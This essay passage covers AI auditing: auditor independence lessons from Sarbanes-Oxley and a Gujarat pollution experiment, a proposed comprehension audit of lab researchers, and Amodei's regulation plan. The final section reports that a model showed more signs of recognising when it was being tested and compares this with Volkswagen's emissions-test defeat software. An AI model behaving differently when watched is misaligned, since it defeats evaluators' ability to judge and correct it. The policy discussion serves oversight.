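In financial auditing, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a board with the power to decide who may audit American public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. But each company still pays its own auditor. Three former heads of the US financial regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the reform did not pass. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

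A board of this kind could therefore provide re-checks and penalties but leave the conflict of interest in place, as licensing did for Gujarat's auditors. An AI board would resemble the Gujarat experiment more closely if it assigned auditors to developers and paid them from an industry levy.

So far, AI has voluntary standards. Bodkin and colleagues describe a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed that governments license private regulators to check AI developers. If developers could choose among these regulators, governments would have to stop them from seeking out the most lenient one.

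#### Comprehension audits

AI laboratories' work is becoming harder for their own staff to follow. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The researchers also found that human reviewers of open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code in June 2026 than in early 2024. The rate fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for the rest. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, although some of the code may need less discussion.

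One proposal is to test whether a laboratory's researchers still understand their own work. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as a change to how the laboratory trains its models, and study it without telling the team. The team would then be called at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes to explain the work without help from AI. They would not have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field knows. If the team failed, the laboratory would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team understood it. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything.

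The auditors would choose some of the work at random. If the team would fail on a fraction *f* of its work, the chance that *n* random audits catch at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 99% chance requires 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if 5% would. The method is therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding, but could easily miss one badly understood project.

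The proposal provides for surprise and consequences better than most AI rules do, but it is weaker on independence. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that outside evaluators mostly depend on laboratories' voluntary cooperation, which casts doubt on whether they are free to report failures. The strongest remedy they discuss is a compulsory audit by an auditor the laboratory did not choose.

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which a failed audit would not restrict development. The pilot would help auditors improve their questions and grading, but it would lack the penalties that probably made Gujarat's factories respond. The audits also measure understanding rather than harm. Engineers who understand their code plausibly catch more of its dangerous mistakes, but a laboratory would have to compare later faults in audited and unaudited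 work to find out.

#### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In the November 2026 essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, also outlined a law for the largest developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

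Evaluators who work inside a laboratory could see far more than auditors who read its reports. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. But evaluators who work alongside staff for months may come to share their assumptions and may hesitate to halt a colleague's project. Rotating the evaluators would help. Having a public body choose and pay them would also help, because a laboratory could not then replace one who caused trouble. Their findings would have consequences if officials had the power to block training and were willing to use it.

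David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. The term describes an industry shaping regulation to serve itself. Large companies might support rules that only they can afford to follow, or rules so lenient that they already comply.

Outsiders can check whether a standard is too lenient. Duflo and colleagues considered whether Gujarat's pollution limit was set at a level that most factories could narrowly meet. If so, the engineers' readings should have clustered just below the limit, as the auditors' readings did, but they were widely scattered. Independent testers could check for leniency in AI regulation by testing whether leading models passed a new legal standard without their developers changing anything.

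The cost to smaller rivals depends on which companies the law covers. A federal law could exempt them from its heaviest duties, as SB 53 does. The waiting period would mainly burden companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Anthropic could still benefit from the plan overall, since it has already paid for much of the work the law would require. But a law can benefit Anthropic and still make the public safer, so Sacks's charge is mainly a reason to have someone other than the developers write the standards and choose the evaluators.

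### Why the results may not carry over to AI

Serious AI accidents are too rare for the method that worked in California to show whether an audit reduces them. Suppose developers had a total of ten serious incidents a year, and a new audit reduced the true rate by 9.4%. The expected number would fall to about nine, but even without the audit, chance could produce anything from 4 to 17 in a typical year. By a standard calculation, researchers comparing two equal groups of developers would need about 1,700 incidents in the unaudited group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five incidents a year in that group, this would take about 340 years.

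Common harms are a better place to start testing whether audits work. New York could repeat the Gujarat experiment with its hiring audits by choosing half of the employers by lottery, assigning their auditors, paying those auditors from a central fund and having a second firm repeat a fifth of the calculations. Researchers could then see whether the hiring software's selection rates became more equal between groups. The city would first have to set a minimum ratio between those rates, because employers now have little reason to fear an accurate audit. The experiment would be much harder with the largest developers, since a lottery among five or six companies would show very little. A lottery among teams within one company might work if some teams knew they would not be audited.

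AI also changes faster than factories. The Gujarat engineers typically returned 10 days after the auditor and measured the same pollutants at the same outlet. In 10 days a developer can change a chatbot's instructions, filters and connected tools, so a result for the old version may not apply to the one customers are using. A second team can check the auditor's work on a stored copy of the old version, but the finding may still not apply to the current one.

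Finally, a model may behave differently when it is being tested, as factories can. In both halves of the Gujarat experiment, factories knew the auditor's dates in advance and could have run their filters harder on those days. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

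Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs than before that the model recognised when it was being tested. Surprising a company's staff with an unannounced visit does not stop a model from recognising the test itself. The AI equivalent of measuring cars on the road would be examining random samples of a model's everyday work. The auditor would need access to the developer's internal logs and, in many cases, to customers' private conversations.
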